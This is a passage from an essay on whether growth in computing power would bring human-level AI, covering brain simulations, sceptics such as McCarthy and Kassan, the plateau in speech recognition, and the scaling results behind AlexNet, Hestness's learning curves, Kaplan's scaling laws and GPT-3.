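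The rival was Dharmendra Modha of IBM. Modha (2007) had announced a mouse-scale network of 8 million neurons with 6,300 synapses each, wired in a synthetic pattern. In November 2009 his group presented a network of a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex has. *The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) describes this network, which ran on 147,456 processors. Linda Vu (2009) adds in *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* that a human-sized version running in real time would need more than 10^18 operations per second. This is over 10,000 times the speed Moravec thought would be enough for a whole brain.

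Markram called the announcement a hoax in an open letter to IBM. The IBM model used "point neurons", each a very simple equation without branches or detailed ion channels, the molecules that produce a neuron's electrical signals. Markram said such neurons leave out 99.999% of the brain, as quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009). He did not think the simulation reached the level of an ant, according to Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM’s Cat Brain Simulation* (2009).

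Modha had said before the announcement that the simulation was functionally less powerful than a cat's brain, and he kept correcting journalists who left out the word "scale", according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009). The work won a Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards achievements in high-performance computing, not neuroscience.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Time to simulate one second |
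|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 10^11 | almost 10^15 | 50 days |
| IBM, mouse scale, 2007 | 8 million | 50 billion | 10 seconds |
| IBM, cat scale, 2009 | 1 billion | 10 trillion | "near real-time", in Vu's words |

Seung thought Markram's complaint also cast doubt on Blue Brain, because anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and say the result is like a brain, and Markram had no clear criterion for judging whether his own model was getting closer to one. IEEE Spectrum reported that nobody had yet simulated even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. The neuroscientist James Olds told the magazine that the field had no theory of which details of the brain matter for thought. He said it needed "an Einstein of neuroscience", much as McCarthy had asked for three Einsteins for AI.

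These projects are good evidence against the idea that a network becomes intelligent once it is big enough. They are weaker evidence against the view of Kurzweil, who wanted researchers to find out what each brain region computes before they built it. But they do show that in 2009 computing power was well ahead of that knowledge.

### Evolving the algorithm

Evolutionary algorithms could find the learning algorithm without a theory of how to design it. They start with many variants of a program, test them on some task, discard the worst, make altered copies of the best, and repeat. The researcher has to provide a way of writing down designs, a test that rewards the right ability, and a great deal of compute. With luck, the process produces a design that passes the test, and nobody needs to understand why it works. This route comes closest to a literal "build it and they will come" because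 the computer does the searching.

The platform Moravec imagined in 1974 was meant to run a search of this kind. In his 2004 account, he describes the idea in one sentence, without explaining what he would have evolved or how he would have tested it.

Kurzweil did not believe that evolutionary search would be enough by itself. He told Lanier that nobody would get human-level intelligence by simply setting up a huge genetic algorithm, and agreed with him that such a search would get stuck in local minima. At a local minimum, every small change to the best design found so far makes it worse, although a very different design would be much better. A faster computer would only make the search get stuck at the same point sooner. So one of the two forecasters whom Branwen remembered as believers in raw computing power had already conceded a main objection to the other's early idea.

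The time and money needed depend on how many designs the search has to try. Suppose that a brain-scale computer runs one candidate at natural speed, that each candidate needs a year of experience before anyone can judge it, and that the search goes through a million candidates. To finish in a year, a single computer would have to be a million times as fast as the brain. That would take another 20 doublings after the hardware date, or thirty years at 18 months each. A rich sponsor could avoid the thirty-year wait by buying a million of Moravec's $1,000 machines for a billion dollars. For a billion candidates, the price would be a trillion dollars.

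The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Biological evolution is a discouraging precedent because it took billions of years, but it was not directed at intelligence, and an engineer could begin with small networks or a partly worked-out design. Kurzweil pointed out to Lanier that evolution had also sped up. The first steps took billions of years, the main body plans tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands. An engineer who can skip the early steps therefore avoids most of the time evolution took. However, the last step was quick because it started from the brain of an ape, and AI researchers had no comparable starting point.

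Moravec notes that several supercomputers of the early 2000s could do more than 10 trillion operations a second, which he had estimated in 1988 was enough to match a whole brain. In 2004 Virginia Tech matched these supercomputers by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars. None of these machines was available for robotics. Seegrid was then building self-navigating vehicles whose onboard computers did about a billion operations a second, which Moravec considered equal to the brainpower of a guppy. Roboticists therefore never got to try the experiment he had imagined in 1974, so we can learn little from the fact that it produced no algorithm.

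### Learning from rich input

Bostrom's 1998 paper describes a network that would learn much as a child does. The network would need a suitable initial structure, a learning rule and plenty of sensory data. Training should then bring it to an adult level of ability.

Data were easy to get, since cameras and microphones were already cheap. How much initial structure the network needs is another form of the question that divided Kurzweil and Myers. A brain built from many copies of a few modules would be fairly easy to set up, but Kurzweil told Lanier that the brain "is not one big neural net" but hundreds of regions with different types of neurons and different patterns of connection.

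The objection applies to this route because it begins with a suitable learning rule, which takes for granted the general algorithm that Branwen found missing. The plan describes what the solution would look like but doesn't explain how to find it.

Candidates for the learning algorithm already existed, including the families of learning methods that Legg was betting on. Kurzweil used neural networks and other self-organising methods in his pattern-recognition work, though he did not consider them "an easy short cut" to intelligence. Another candidate, from neuroscience, was Hebb's rule, under which the connection between cells that are active together grows stronger. Markram had done pioneering experiments on how the timing of the two cells' signals affects the connection, and Seung notes that both Markram's simulations and Modha's included versions of the rule.

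The simulations covered too little time to show whether a brain-like learning rule does not work at large scale or only needs longer to learn. A child learns for years, but even in the mouse-scale run, a year of experience would have taken ten years to simulate. *K computer is unleashed for largest neuronal network simulation ever* (2014) describes a later run on a Japanese supercomputer, with 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, in which one second of activity took 40 minutes. At that rate a year of experience would take 2,400 years, for a network with under 2% of the neurons in Izhikevich's model. To simulate a year of experience in one year, researchers would need a machine 2,400 times as fast, which is about seventeen years away if speed doubles every 18 months.

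## Why sceptics called the argument magical thinking

John McCarthy told Moravec in the 1970s that AI lacked theory, and three decades later he had not changed his mind. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of answers for lay readers, McCarthy (2007) noted that some people thought AI needed much faster computers as well as new ideas. His own opinion was that the computers of thirty years earlier "were fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He added that most AI researchers believed the field needed new fundamental ideas, and that nobody could therefore predict when human-level AI would come.

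This is a very strong claim. According to Moravec, AI programs of the late 1970s ran on about 1 MIPS, and he estimated that matching a brain would take 100 million MIPS. The two men therefore disagreed by a factor of 10^8, which is nearly 27 doublings, or about forty years of progress if computing power doubles every 18 months.

### Missing ideas

McCarthy argued that whenever people do a task better than computers, or computers need a lot of computation to do it as well as people, the program's designers don't understand the mental mechanisms involved. His example was Deep Blue, which played chess at world-champion level but did many millions of times as much computation as a human player. He thought the extra computation made up for a mechanism the program lacked.

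In 2007, programs still played Go, the East Asian board game, very badly, although programmers had put considerable effort into it, if less than into chess. McCarthy thought a good player mentally divides a Go position into several smaller ones, analyses each, and then works out how they affect one another. People do this in chess too. Chess programs treated the board as a whole and made up for it with speed, but speed was not enough in Go. He called this a "scandalous weakness", and complained that competition and commerce had spoiled chess as a scientific subject, as if geneticists after 1910 had organised fruit fly races and bred flies to win them.

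The Go example is a fair objection to generalising from Deep Blue, since faster hardware had helped little even with another board game.

McCarthy's rule about heavy computation is harder to accept as an argument against the forecasts, because it leads to the same conclusion whether or not they come true. Suppose a laboratory built a machine that matched people at everything by using an enormous amount of compute. By his rule, the compute would prove that the designers still did not understand intelligence. McCarthy, who wanted a science of intelligence, might well be right about that, but the machine that Moravec and the other forecasters predicted would still exist.

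McCarthy also had no positive evidence that 1 MIPS was enough. Nobody had written a program that came close to general intelligence on a 1 MIPS machine, and Moravec had found such a machine too slow even for stereoscopic vision. If a task fails on a slow computer, one can always blame an undiscovered idea. McCarthy wrote that a "child machine", which improves by reading and by learning from experience, would eventually work, but he refused to put a date on it.

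### Software and chips

Lanier complained in 2000 that software problems might cancel out the gains from Moore's Law. The computer scientist Peter Kassan gave the popular version of this complaint a few years later in *A.I. Gone Awry*, an article for the magazine Skeptic. He wrote that a personal computer was about a hundred thousand times as powerful as one from 25 years before, but a word processor was not a hundred thousand times better. He cited a saying attributed to the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth, that software gets slower faster than hardware gets faster.

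Kurzweil had already answered Lanier on this point in a reply on Edge, saying that software was also improving exponentially, but more slowly than hardware. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power a given sum could buy doubled about every year. He said his teams of three or four people could do in a few months what would have taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier.

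These figures support Lanier's argument more than Kurzweil's. If both trends had continued from 2001 to 2020, when Kurzweil expected the hardware to be ready, computing power per dollar would have grown about 500,000-fold and programmers' productivity about ninefold. Productivity also measures how quickly people finish a program once they know what it should do. Nobody knew how to specify the learning algorithm, and there is no reason to think that better programming tools speed up its discovery as much as they speed up ordinary programming.

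Kurzweil had a better answer to the worry that large programs become so brittle that small faults make the whole program fail. The self-organising methods he used in pattern recognition could produce complex behaviour that nobody had programmed.

Kassan missed this in his best-known calculation, where he assumed one line of code for each of the thousand trillion synapses in the cortex and got a program 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows. He wrote that the chance of finishing such a project was "effectively zero". He admitted that the program might be fairly simple, with all the complexity in the data about each neuron and synapse, but he called the distinction between program and data unimportant. The distinction is crucial for a learning system such as GPT-3, whose connection strengths were learned in training, not written by programmers. Kassan's complaint about repairs is stronger.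 He pointed out that if a trained network goes wrong, engineers have no specification to check it against and cannot trace the fault to a particular line. That is a good reason to distrust such a system, but it doesn't prevent anyone from building one.

He also described an attempt to supply the missing software by hand. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to give a computer common sense by typing in enough knowledge. He expected Cyc to hold 30 to 50% of "consensus reality" by 1994 and to have human-level breadth and depth of knowledge by 2001. His main co-worker, R.V. Guha, left in 1994 and said the following year that people generally regarded the project as a failure. McCarthy was kinder in 2007, calling its collection of facts large but spotty. Kassan counted Cyc as evidence against AI in general, but its record was equally consistent with Moravec's view that it was a mistake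 to start from conscious knowledge.

### The stall in speech recognition

Speech recognition came closer to testing whether computing power brings ability. IEEE's *Speech Recognition* (2021) describes a 1952 Bell Labs machine, AUDREY, that could recognise digits spoken by one person. By the 1990s the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was publishing regular scores. Kurzweil himself had used speech recognition to show Lanier how software improves. In 1985, he wrote, $5,000 bought a program with a 1,000-word vocabulary that needed three hours of training and a pause between words. In 2001, $50 bought one with a 100,000-word vocabulary that followed continuous speech and needed five minutes of training.

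The blogger Robert Fortner used speech recognition to argue the opposite in *Rest in Peas* (2010). He said that its core machinery dated from the 1950s and 1960s and had not changed since. He attributed the gains mainly to faster computers and much larger collections of digital text, so Kurzweil's example was little evidence about software.

The recognisers needed both because they worked by playing the odds. "Recognize speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound almost the same, so a program has to weigh the sound against how often people use each string of words. In its standard form, the program picks the string W that gives the highest value of

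P(sounds | W) × P(W).

The first term is the probability of hearing those sounds if the speaker said W, and the second is the probability that anyone says W at all. Fortner's example is the phrase "serve as the inspiration", which is ten times as likely as "serve as the installation". The sounds would have to favour "installation" by more than ten to one for the program to choose it. More text gives better estimates of P(W), and a faster computer can compare more strings.

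Speech recognisers improved quickly at first, getting 90% of words wrong in 1993 and fewer than half wrong two years later. They reached 80% accuracy in 2001 and then, according to Fortner, stopped improving. Neither faster computers nor the trillion-word collection that Google published in 2006 made them more accurate. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon checked again in 2006 and found no change. People get up to 98% of words right, and the gap is wider for whole sentences. If errors fall at random, a recogniser with 80% accuracy gets a ten-word sentence entirely right about one time in nine, while a person does so about four times in five.

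In *Speech recognition technology*, Levinson disagreed with the view, expressed in two papers he was introducing, that incremental improvement would bring machines up to human performance. He said the goal required "a revolution in our thinking". In *Using Speech Technologies for Information Access*, Garofolo of NIST recalled that people had blamed the failure of early, AI-based speech recognition on the slow computers of the time. After a decade of major advances in computing power, successful communication with machines in human language was still elusive. This counts directly against Moravec's explanation for AI's lost decades, at least in speech recognition.

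Econlib (2010) soon cited Fortner's post as proof that raw computing power does not solve complex problems, and called it silly to predict brain emulation from the year a computer has as many logic gates as the brain has neurons. In the comments, Mark Bahner objected that Fortner had cherry-picked his chart. The curve he chose ended in 2002, too early to show a decade of stagnation. Another curve on the same NIST chart, for conversational speech, ran to 2004 and was still improving.

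Bahner had a point, because Fortner's own post gives 2002 as the last year in which NIST tested conversational speech. The evidence for a long plateau is therefore a year or two of scores and the check in 2006. Bahner also cited Nuance's claim that its dictation program, NaturallySpeaking, was 99% accurate straight after installation. But that figure was for one person dictating into a microphone, which is much easier to transcribe than two strangers talking on the telephone. For telephone conversations, Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* reported error rates of 25 to 30%, somewhat worse than Fortner's figure. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started two new programmes to reduce the errors.

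The trade press disliked the word "death". Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* called Fortner's post "poorly informed" and compared it to declaring aeronautical engineering dead because airliners cannot fly people to the moon. Software can be useful long before it matches HAL 9000, the talking computer in the film *2001*. But a forecast of human-level AI predicts software that does reach that standard, so the comparison does not answer Fortner's main point.

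Even on a generous reading of the critics, progress had slowed a great deal while compute and data grew quickly. The case shows that a method can stop improving while getting more of both, which anyone forecasting from hardware has to take into account. It is weaker evidence about whether researchers would find a better method. Fortner cited a group of leading academics who thought they needed to understand how the brain processes language, and he noted that this made AI a precondition for speech recognition, when it was supposed to be the result. He also pointed to a 1986 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, which claimed that computers cannot understand language at all. Phones now routinely transcribe everyday speech, so the plateau, at least, was temporary.

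### Whether speed explains anything

The word "magical" in Branwen's recollection points to a gap in the explanation. Someone who says that a fast enough computer will become intelligent hasn't explained how speed produces intelligence. In a review for The New York Review of Books, the philosopher John Searle asked Kurzweil why an increase in computing power should automatically generate intelligence.

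According to Searle, Kurzweil answered that intelligence consists of the right formulas in the right combination, which a machine applies over and over until it solves the problem. Computing power lets the machine apply them quickly. Researchers would also need "the complete set of unifying formulas that underlie intelligence". Evolution had found them in a few billion years, people had made a good start in a few thousand, and they would probably finish in a few more decades.

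This explanation involves nothing magical, but it now depends entirely on the formulas, and the growth of computing power has no bearing on when people will complete the set. Kurzweil's "few more decades" comes from a pattern of intervals that shrink from billions of years to thousands, and the next step in that pattern is a guess.

Kassan found a similar gap in the plans of Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, who founded a company in 2005 to reach human-level AI through neuroscience. Hawkins proposed to give a machine artificial senses and let it learn, build a model of its world and make predictions. The proposal may be sensible, but it lists what a learning machine would do without supplying a learning algorithm. Kassan noted that Alan Turing had suggested much the same in 1948, and wrote, "We don't know what to build, much less how to build it."

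The sceptics were right that the forecasters could not say what the algorithm would be. But people can find things they cannot explain, and Moravec's idea of evolving the algorithms relied on this. If the sceptics concluded that nobody would find the algorithm without a theory, they went too far, because they were assuming an answer to the disputed question of how people find algorithms.

Searle's own, unrelated objection was that computers would still not be conscious, even if Kurzweil was right about the growth of computing power and about everything computers would do. He imagined a man who does not know chess, locked in a room with a rule book that tells him which symbols to hand back for the symbols he receives. If the rules are good enough, the man wins his games without understanding anything about chess, and Searle thought that no computer could understand more than this man does.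 Elsewhere in the review, he compared a simulated brain to a simulated stomach, which will not digest a pizza.

If Searle is right, a computer would lack consciousness whatever its speed or algorithm. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi disagreed in IEEE Spectrum's June 2008 special report on the singularity. They thought that people would eventually build conscious machines, because consciousness depends on how far a system integrates information. Neither position affects when a machine could do a person's work, so the rest of the argument does not depend on whether machines are conscious.

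### Sceptics who thought the brain was out of reach

McCarthy thought the hardware had been ready since the 1970s. Other sceptics thought it was nowhere near ready, and disputed the estimate of the brain's processing power.

Kassan belonged to both groups. Besides the missing theory, he stressed how much a real synapse does. He put the data needed to describe one at between ten thousand and several million numbers, which a computer might have to process a thousand times a second. With a thousand trillion synapses in the cortex, the lowest of these figures comes to

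10^15 synapses × 10^4 numbers × 10^3 times per second = 10^22 numbers per second.

That is 100 million times Moravec's estimate for the whole brain. It is also 10^16 times what McCarthy thought was enough, if processing one number takes about one instruction. At 18 months per doubling, computers would take eighty years to get from McCarthy's figure to this one.

Kassan also wrote that the cortex was at least 600 billion times more complicated than any artificial neural network yet devised, but he miscalculated. He gave a network with three layers of 64 units each up to 17 million connections, which is 64 to the fourth power. A network wired as he describes has only about 12,000. The correct number would help his case, making the cortex look over a thousand times more complicated still. But he had chosen a typical network of the time, and the largest were far larger. Izhikevich's simulation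 of October 2005 had nearly as many synapses as Kassan gives the cortex, though each was far simpler than a real one.

Sandberg and Moravec disagreed about whether a machine needs all that detail. Kassan said there was "no hope" of modelling the brain without a detailed model of the chemistry of synapses. He may be right about modelling the brain, but GPT-3 writes coherent prose even though, like the small networks Kassan dismissed, it represents each connection with a single number.

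In the *IEEE Spectrum* report, the science writer John Horgan calculated that the brain's thousand trillion synapses, each handling ten signals a second, perform 10^16 operations a second, which supercomputers would pass within a decade. The neurobiologist Steven Rose suspected that such estimates are too low. He thought that the brain also computes at scales above and below single neurons and synapses, through genes, hormones and other processes, and that its total power might be many orders of magnitude greater. People who expected AI had considered this possibility too. *Excerpts from The Spike* describes optimists of the 1990s who expected machines to match people between 2005 and 2030, and others who thought that the brain does its processing inside its cells, which would mean that machines needed a million times more computing power and would take about thirty years longer to match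 people.

A third doubt concerned how much computation the search would take. The blog post *The Singularity, AI and IEEE* (2008) draws on the computer scientist Eric Baum's book *What is Thought?* for the argument that evolution packed a huge amount of information into the structure of the brain, and that AI researchers would somehow have to do that work again. Even a very crude estimate of the computation that nature used gives a pessimistic outlook. The blogger was confident that during his lifetime no machine would pass a strong version of the Turing test, in which it has to be taken for a human in conversation.

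Baum's argument is almost the reverse of Branwen's old complaint. Baum accepts that computation can find the algorithm, since evolution did so, but objects that the forecasters counted only the computation needed to run one brain and forgot what was needed to produce its design. On this view, more compute would help a great deal, but there was far too little of it.

The disagreement among the sceptics doesn't make the forecasts any more reliable, because a date can be wrong for either reason. But it limits the evidence each sceptic can use. McCarthy believed the computers had been adequate all along, so he could cite decades of failure as a sign that the ideas were hard to find. Rose could not make that argument, because if the brain is far more powerful than any computer, AI would have failed whether the ideas were easy or hard to find.

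### What the argument defeats

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, attribute this argument to Moravec, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and the novelist Vernor Vinge. Within several decades, processing power beyond that of the human brain will be cheap. If it is cheap, somebody will probably develop the software for human-level AI within another two decades. Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

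The missing-ideas argument refutes only the claim that hardware is sufficient. This version of the hardware argument also allows twenty years for the software, so a sceptic who rejects it has to argue that twenty years is too short. That requires estimating how likely the discovery is in any one year.

Suppose that this chance, p, is the same every year once the hardware exists. The probability that someone finds the algorithm within n years is then

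1 − (1 − p)^n.

For an even chance within twenty years, p has to be about 3.4%. For an even chance within the ten years Kurzweil put between hardware and software, it has to be about 6.7%. If p is 1%, the chance within twenty years is only 18%, and it takes 69 years to reach an even chance. A forecaster and a sceptic can therefore agree about everything in the argument except whether p is nearer to 1% or to 5%, and neither side had a way to measure it.

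Even if McCarthy was right that the computers of 1977 were fast enough, the record of failure is weaker evidence than one might expect. With p at 3.4%, researchers would still have had about a 35% chance of finding nothing in the thirty years up to 2007. At Kurzweil's rate, the chance would have been about one in eight. Thirty years without success therefore make the higher rate look doubtful but are quite compatible with the lower one. If AI needs more computing power than was available in those years, the failures are not evidence against either rate.

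By 2012, some people who took the prospect of superhuman machines seriously had stopped assuming that hardware trends determine progress in software. Muehlhauser (2012), for example, argued without this assumption that human-level AI would probably lead to vastly superhuman AI. Dropping the assumption meant giving up the forecast date but not the rest of the argument.

The formula holds p constant, but on the compute-first view p rises with the computing power that researchers have. McCarthy's argument implies that p hardly rises, since he thought researchers had more than enough speed and lacked ideas. The speech recognition stall doesn't settle the question, because it only shows what happened when one old method got more compute. Researchers had to try other learning algorithms at much larger scale to find out whether faster machines lead people to better methods or make neglected ones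 work. By Kassan's account, a typical artificial neural network in the mid-2000s had a few hundred units at most, so its limitations were poor evidence of what the same kind of network would do at a million times the size.

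## What happened when existing learning algorithms were given more compute

The learning algorithm for those much larger networks, backpropagation, already existed. Several people had invented it independently in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the lecture slides *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets* by Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. A standard textbook already covered it in the mid-2000s, when Branwen thought that no general algorithm existed. But most researchers had given up on it by the 1990s because it worked badly on networks with many layers.

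### How backpropagation works and why it failed at first

The units of such a network sit in layers. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, multiplied by the strengths of their connections, and passes the total through a fixed curve to get its own output. Training repeats four steps:

1. The network turns an example, such as a picture, into a guess.
2. The program compares the guess with the correct answer and measures the error.
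3. For every connection, the program works out the gradient, which is how much the error would change if that connection were slightly stronger. It starts at the last layer and moves backwards. As Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains, the chain rule from school calculus gives the gradients in one layer from those in the layer after it.
4. The program shifts every strength a little in the direction that reduces the error, and moves on to the next example.

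The backward pass takes only about twice as much calculation as the guess, however many connections the network has. A program that slightly changed one connection at a time to measure its effect would need a separate guess for each connection, or 175 billion guesses per step for a network the size of GPT-3.

Deep networks learned poorly because the chain rule multiplies the gradient by another factor at every layer. Many networks passed each unit's input through the S-shaped logistic function, whose slope is never more than 1/4. If the connection strengths contribute a factor of about 1, ten layers shrink the gradient by a factor of at least 4^10, or about a million, and the first layers hardly learn anything. Poor starting strengths made this vanishing gradient problem worse, since small ones shrink the gradient further and large ones push units onto the flat ends of the curve, where the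 slope is almost zero. Small datasets caused a separate problem, because a network with many connections can memorise a few thousand examples and still fail on new ones. Slow computers also limited how much training researchers could do to improve the first layers.

Around 2006 several groups overcame these difficulties with pre-training. They trained one layer at a time to model its input, without labels, and used backpropagation only to fine-tune the result. In 2009 Hinton and two colleagues applied this to TIMIT, a standard speech test, and got 23.0% of the speech sounds wrong. The previous best was 24.4%, from an average of several models. The gain was modest, but it came a year before Fortner declared speech recognition dead.

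Pre-training was a new idea of the kind the sceptics had asked for. Hinton later decided that deep networks could manage without it, though it still helped when labelled data were scarce. His slides, which date from the mid-2010s, say that everyone had drawn the wrong conclusions about the failure of backpropagation in 1986, and give four reasons for it:

- the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small;
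- the computers were millions of times too slow;
- researchers set the starting strengths "in a stupid way";
- they used the wrong type of curve in the units.

Two of these reasons concern resources and two concern method, so the list does not support the view that only hardware was missing. But the mistakes in method were small. A better rule for the starting strengths and a simpler curve take a few lines of code, far less than the work of McCarthy's two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *AI's Scale* (2026), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie quotes a more one-sided statement by Hinton from 2019. Hinton recalls that he and his colleagues had blamed their algorithms, when "it was mainly a question of scale". Hinton had championed neural networks for decades and had reason to remember it that way, so the experiments are better evidence than his recollections.

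### Old methods with more data and faster chips

In 2001 Banko and Brill trained existing methods to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than", using larger and larger parts of a billion-word collection of text. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reports that the average error appears to have followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by the same proportion. Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* lists the experiment among cases where one method overtakes another as the data grow. In such cases the best method on a small dataset may not be the best on a large one, so researchers who compared algorithms at small scale could have rejected the one they needed. The task was narrow, however, and the experiment was about data more than computing power.

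In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether backpropagation really failed on deep networks or only needed more training time. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, on which the best results had come from increasingly complicated methods. They trained five networks with plain backpropagation, starting from random connection strengths and without pre-training. The networks had two to nine layers between input and output and up to 12 million connections.

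The hardware was one graphics card, which people mostly bought for video games. It ran backpropagation 40 times as fast as the computer's main processor. The best network took 114.5 hours to train, nearly five days. At the main processor's speed, it would have taken more than six months. Before each pass through the training set, the program slightly rotated, stretched and warped all the images, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice.

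The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous records were 0.39% and 0.40%, but a difference of four or five digits could easily be luck. The comparison with earlier plain networks is more informative, because one with a single layer of 800 units had an error rate of 0.70%, twice as high. Error also fell steadily across the first four new networks as they grew, from 0.49% to 0.35%. Depth alone did not explain the improvement, since the nine-layer network had an error rate of 0.44% despite being larger than some that did better. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) later reported an error rate of 0.31% from combining several networks.

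Cireşan and colleagues used an old learning algorithm without changing it, and even their technique for warping images dated from 2003. They concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". They estimated that computing power per euro grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000 each decade, which amounts to a factor of 60,000 to 16 million from 1986 to 2010. That fits Hinton's "millions of times too slow". A sceptic could still reply that reading digits is a very small part of intelligence and that earlier methods already did it well.

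### AlexNet

Recognising objects in photographs was much harder. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University and her colleagues had built ImageNet, a collection of millions of pictures. According to MacKenzie, they recruited some 49,000 people over the Internet to label the pictures. The 2012 competition used 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories, for training. A program got a picture right if the correct category was among its five best guesses.

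Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network, later known as AlexNet, that ran on two Nvidia graphics chips in Krizhevsky's bedroom. Its error rate was 16.4%. Four established groups followed: the University of Tokyo with 26.1%, Oxford with 26.9%, a French team from INRIA and Xerox with 27.0%, and Amsterdam with 29.5%. AlexNet made 37% fewer errors than Tokyo's system. Hinton describes the rival systems as complicated, with several stages and a lot of hand engineering.

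AlexNet was a large network trained by backpropagation, like Cireşan's, but the Toronto group also changed the method. They used rectified linear units, which output zero if the total of their signals is negative and the total itself otherwise:

output = max(0, total).

The slope of this curve is 1 for any positive total, so an active unit does not shrink the gradient. They also used dropout, which leaves out each unit in certain layers with a probability of one half every time the program processes a training example. After training, all the units take part, with their outgoing strengths halved. Dropout makes memorising the training examples much harder, and its effect is close to averaging a huge number of different networks. The early layers used a design that goes back to 1987, called a convolutional network, in which many copies of the same feature detector share one set of strengths.

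The learning algorithm already existed, but the group had changed the network it trained. We can't tell from the competition how much each change contributed, because the entries differed from one another in almost every respect. Cireşan's earlier network used neither rectified units nor dropout, but its task was easier, with images of only 28 by 28 pixels.

Of the ingredients that went into AlexNet, ImageNet fits the brain-scale forecasts least well. Bostrom had expected data to be easy to get, but AlexNet needed labelled pictures, and the labels had to come from thousands of people, however cheap computing became. The graphics chips fit the forecasts better, because Moravec had counted on ordinary buyers to support the growth of computing power, and the market for video games did so.

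### Learning curves across four fields

A single victory is weak evidence of what the next increase in scale would bring. Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured the effects of scale systematically for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In each field they trained leading network designs on random subsets of the data, starting in some cases with 0.1% and roughly doubling the amount each time. At every step they searched for the network size that gave the lowest error on examples kept back from training. The work took about 50 years of processing time on graphics chips, spread over many machines.

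Error followed a power law in every field,

error = a × m^(−b),

where m is the number of training examples and b sets how steeply the error falls. The last two columns of the table follow from the measured values of b, and the last one assumes that the curve continues without flattening.

| Field | b | Fall in error per doubling of data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (best guess) | 0.309 | 19% | 9 times |
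| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 8% | 225 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 4% | 39,000 times |

Better designs lowered the error curves but did not make them steeper. Two different types of network for predicting words had almost the same slope, b. In character prediction, a better procedure for adjusting the network's connection strengths lowered the error by about 5%, roughly the same reduction as training on 1.7 times as much data. If this holds generally, a better algorithm reaches a given error with less data, but each doubling of the data still lowers the error by the same percentage as before.

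Two findings help explain why researchers had underrated these methods. On ImageNet, networks trained on fewer than about 25 pictures per category did no better than random guessing. The same algorithm worked well with more pictures, but nobody could have predicted this from the small experiment. In speech recognition, a network with 1.7 million connections stopped improving after about 170 hours of recordings, while one with 6 million kept improving until about 860 hours. Researchers who only added data to the smaller network would have thought the method had reached its limit. The speech recognisers of the 2000s used a different method and may have stalled for other reasons, but their plateau would have looked much the same.

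Hestness and colleagues did not change any algorithms to get these results, but most of the designs they used were only a few years old. Their curves show how a good design, once found, improves with more data. They noted that finding such a design often depends on "unreliable epiphany".

### The first scaling laws for language

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, extended the measurements to compute. They used the Transformer, a 2017 network design that can draw directly on any earlier part of a passage when predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The error measure, called the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means the network typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−2), or about 14%.

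The networks ranged from 768 parameters (the usual name for connection strengths and similar trained numbers) to 1.5 billion. When neither of the other two quantities was holding the network back, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the compute C as follows:

- L is proportional to N^(−0.076);
- L is proportional to D^(−0.095);
- L is proportional to C^(−0.050), if one divides the compute in the best way between size and data.

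The loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05), so ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. This trend held over eight powers of ten in compute, and 0.05 is close to the 0.048 in the formula that Branwen applied to GPT-3.

Changing the ratio of a Transformer's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent, but the type of network did matter. LSTMs, a design from the 1990s, predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers of the same size, but fell behind on later ones. The Transformer was thus a real improvement in method, though it still learns by backpropagation. It appeared eight years after Legg had named finding the right algorithms as the main remaining question.

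Kaplan and colleagues found that, even with the right design, increasing only the size of the network or only the amount of data brings diminishing returns. They estimated that a network eight times as large needs about five times as much data.

### GPT-3

OpenAI then built GPT-3, a network more than a hundred times larger than any in that study. It used an architecture from early 2018 that Branwen calls obsolete, and it trained on about 300 billion tokens. Branwen had expected the curves to start bending at around 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 was well past that size and its loss was still falling along the predicted curve.

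He was more surprised that GPT-3 could pick up a task from its prompt. In a few-shot test, the user writes a handful of worked examples followed by a new question, and the network continues the text with an answer while its connection strengths stay fixed. Nobody had designed GPT-3 to do this. Some researchers take this ability as a sign that training had produced a second learning procedure inside the network.

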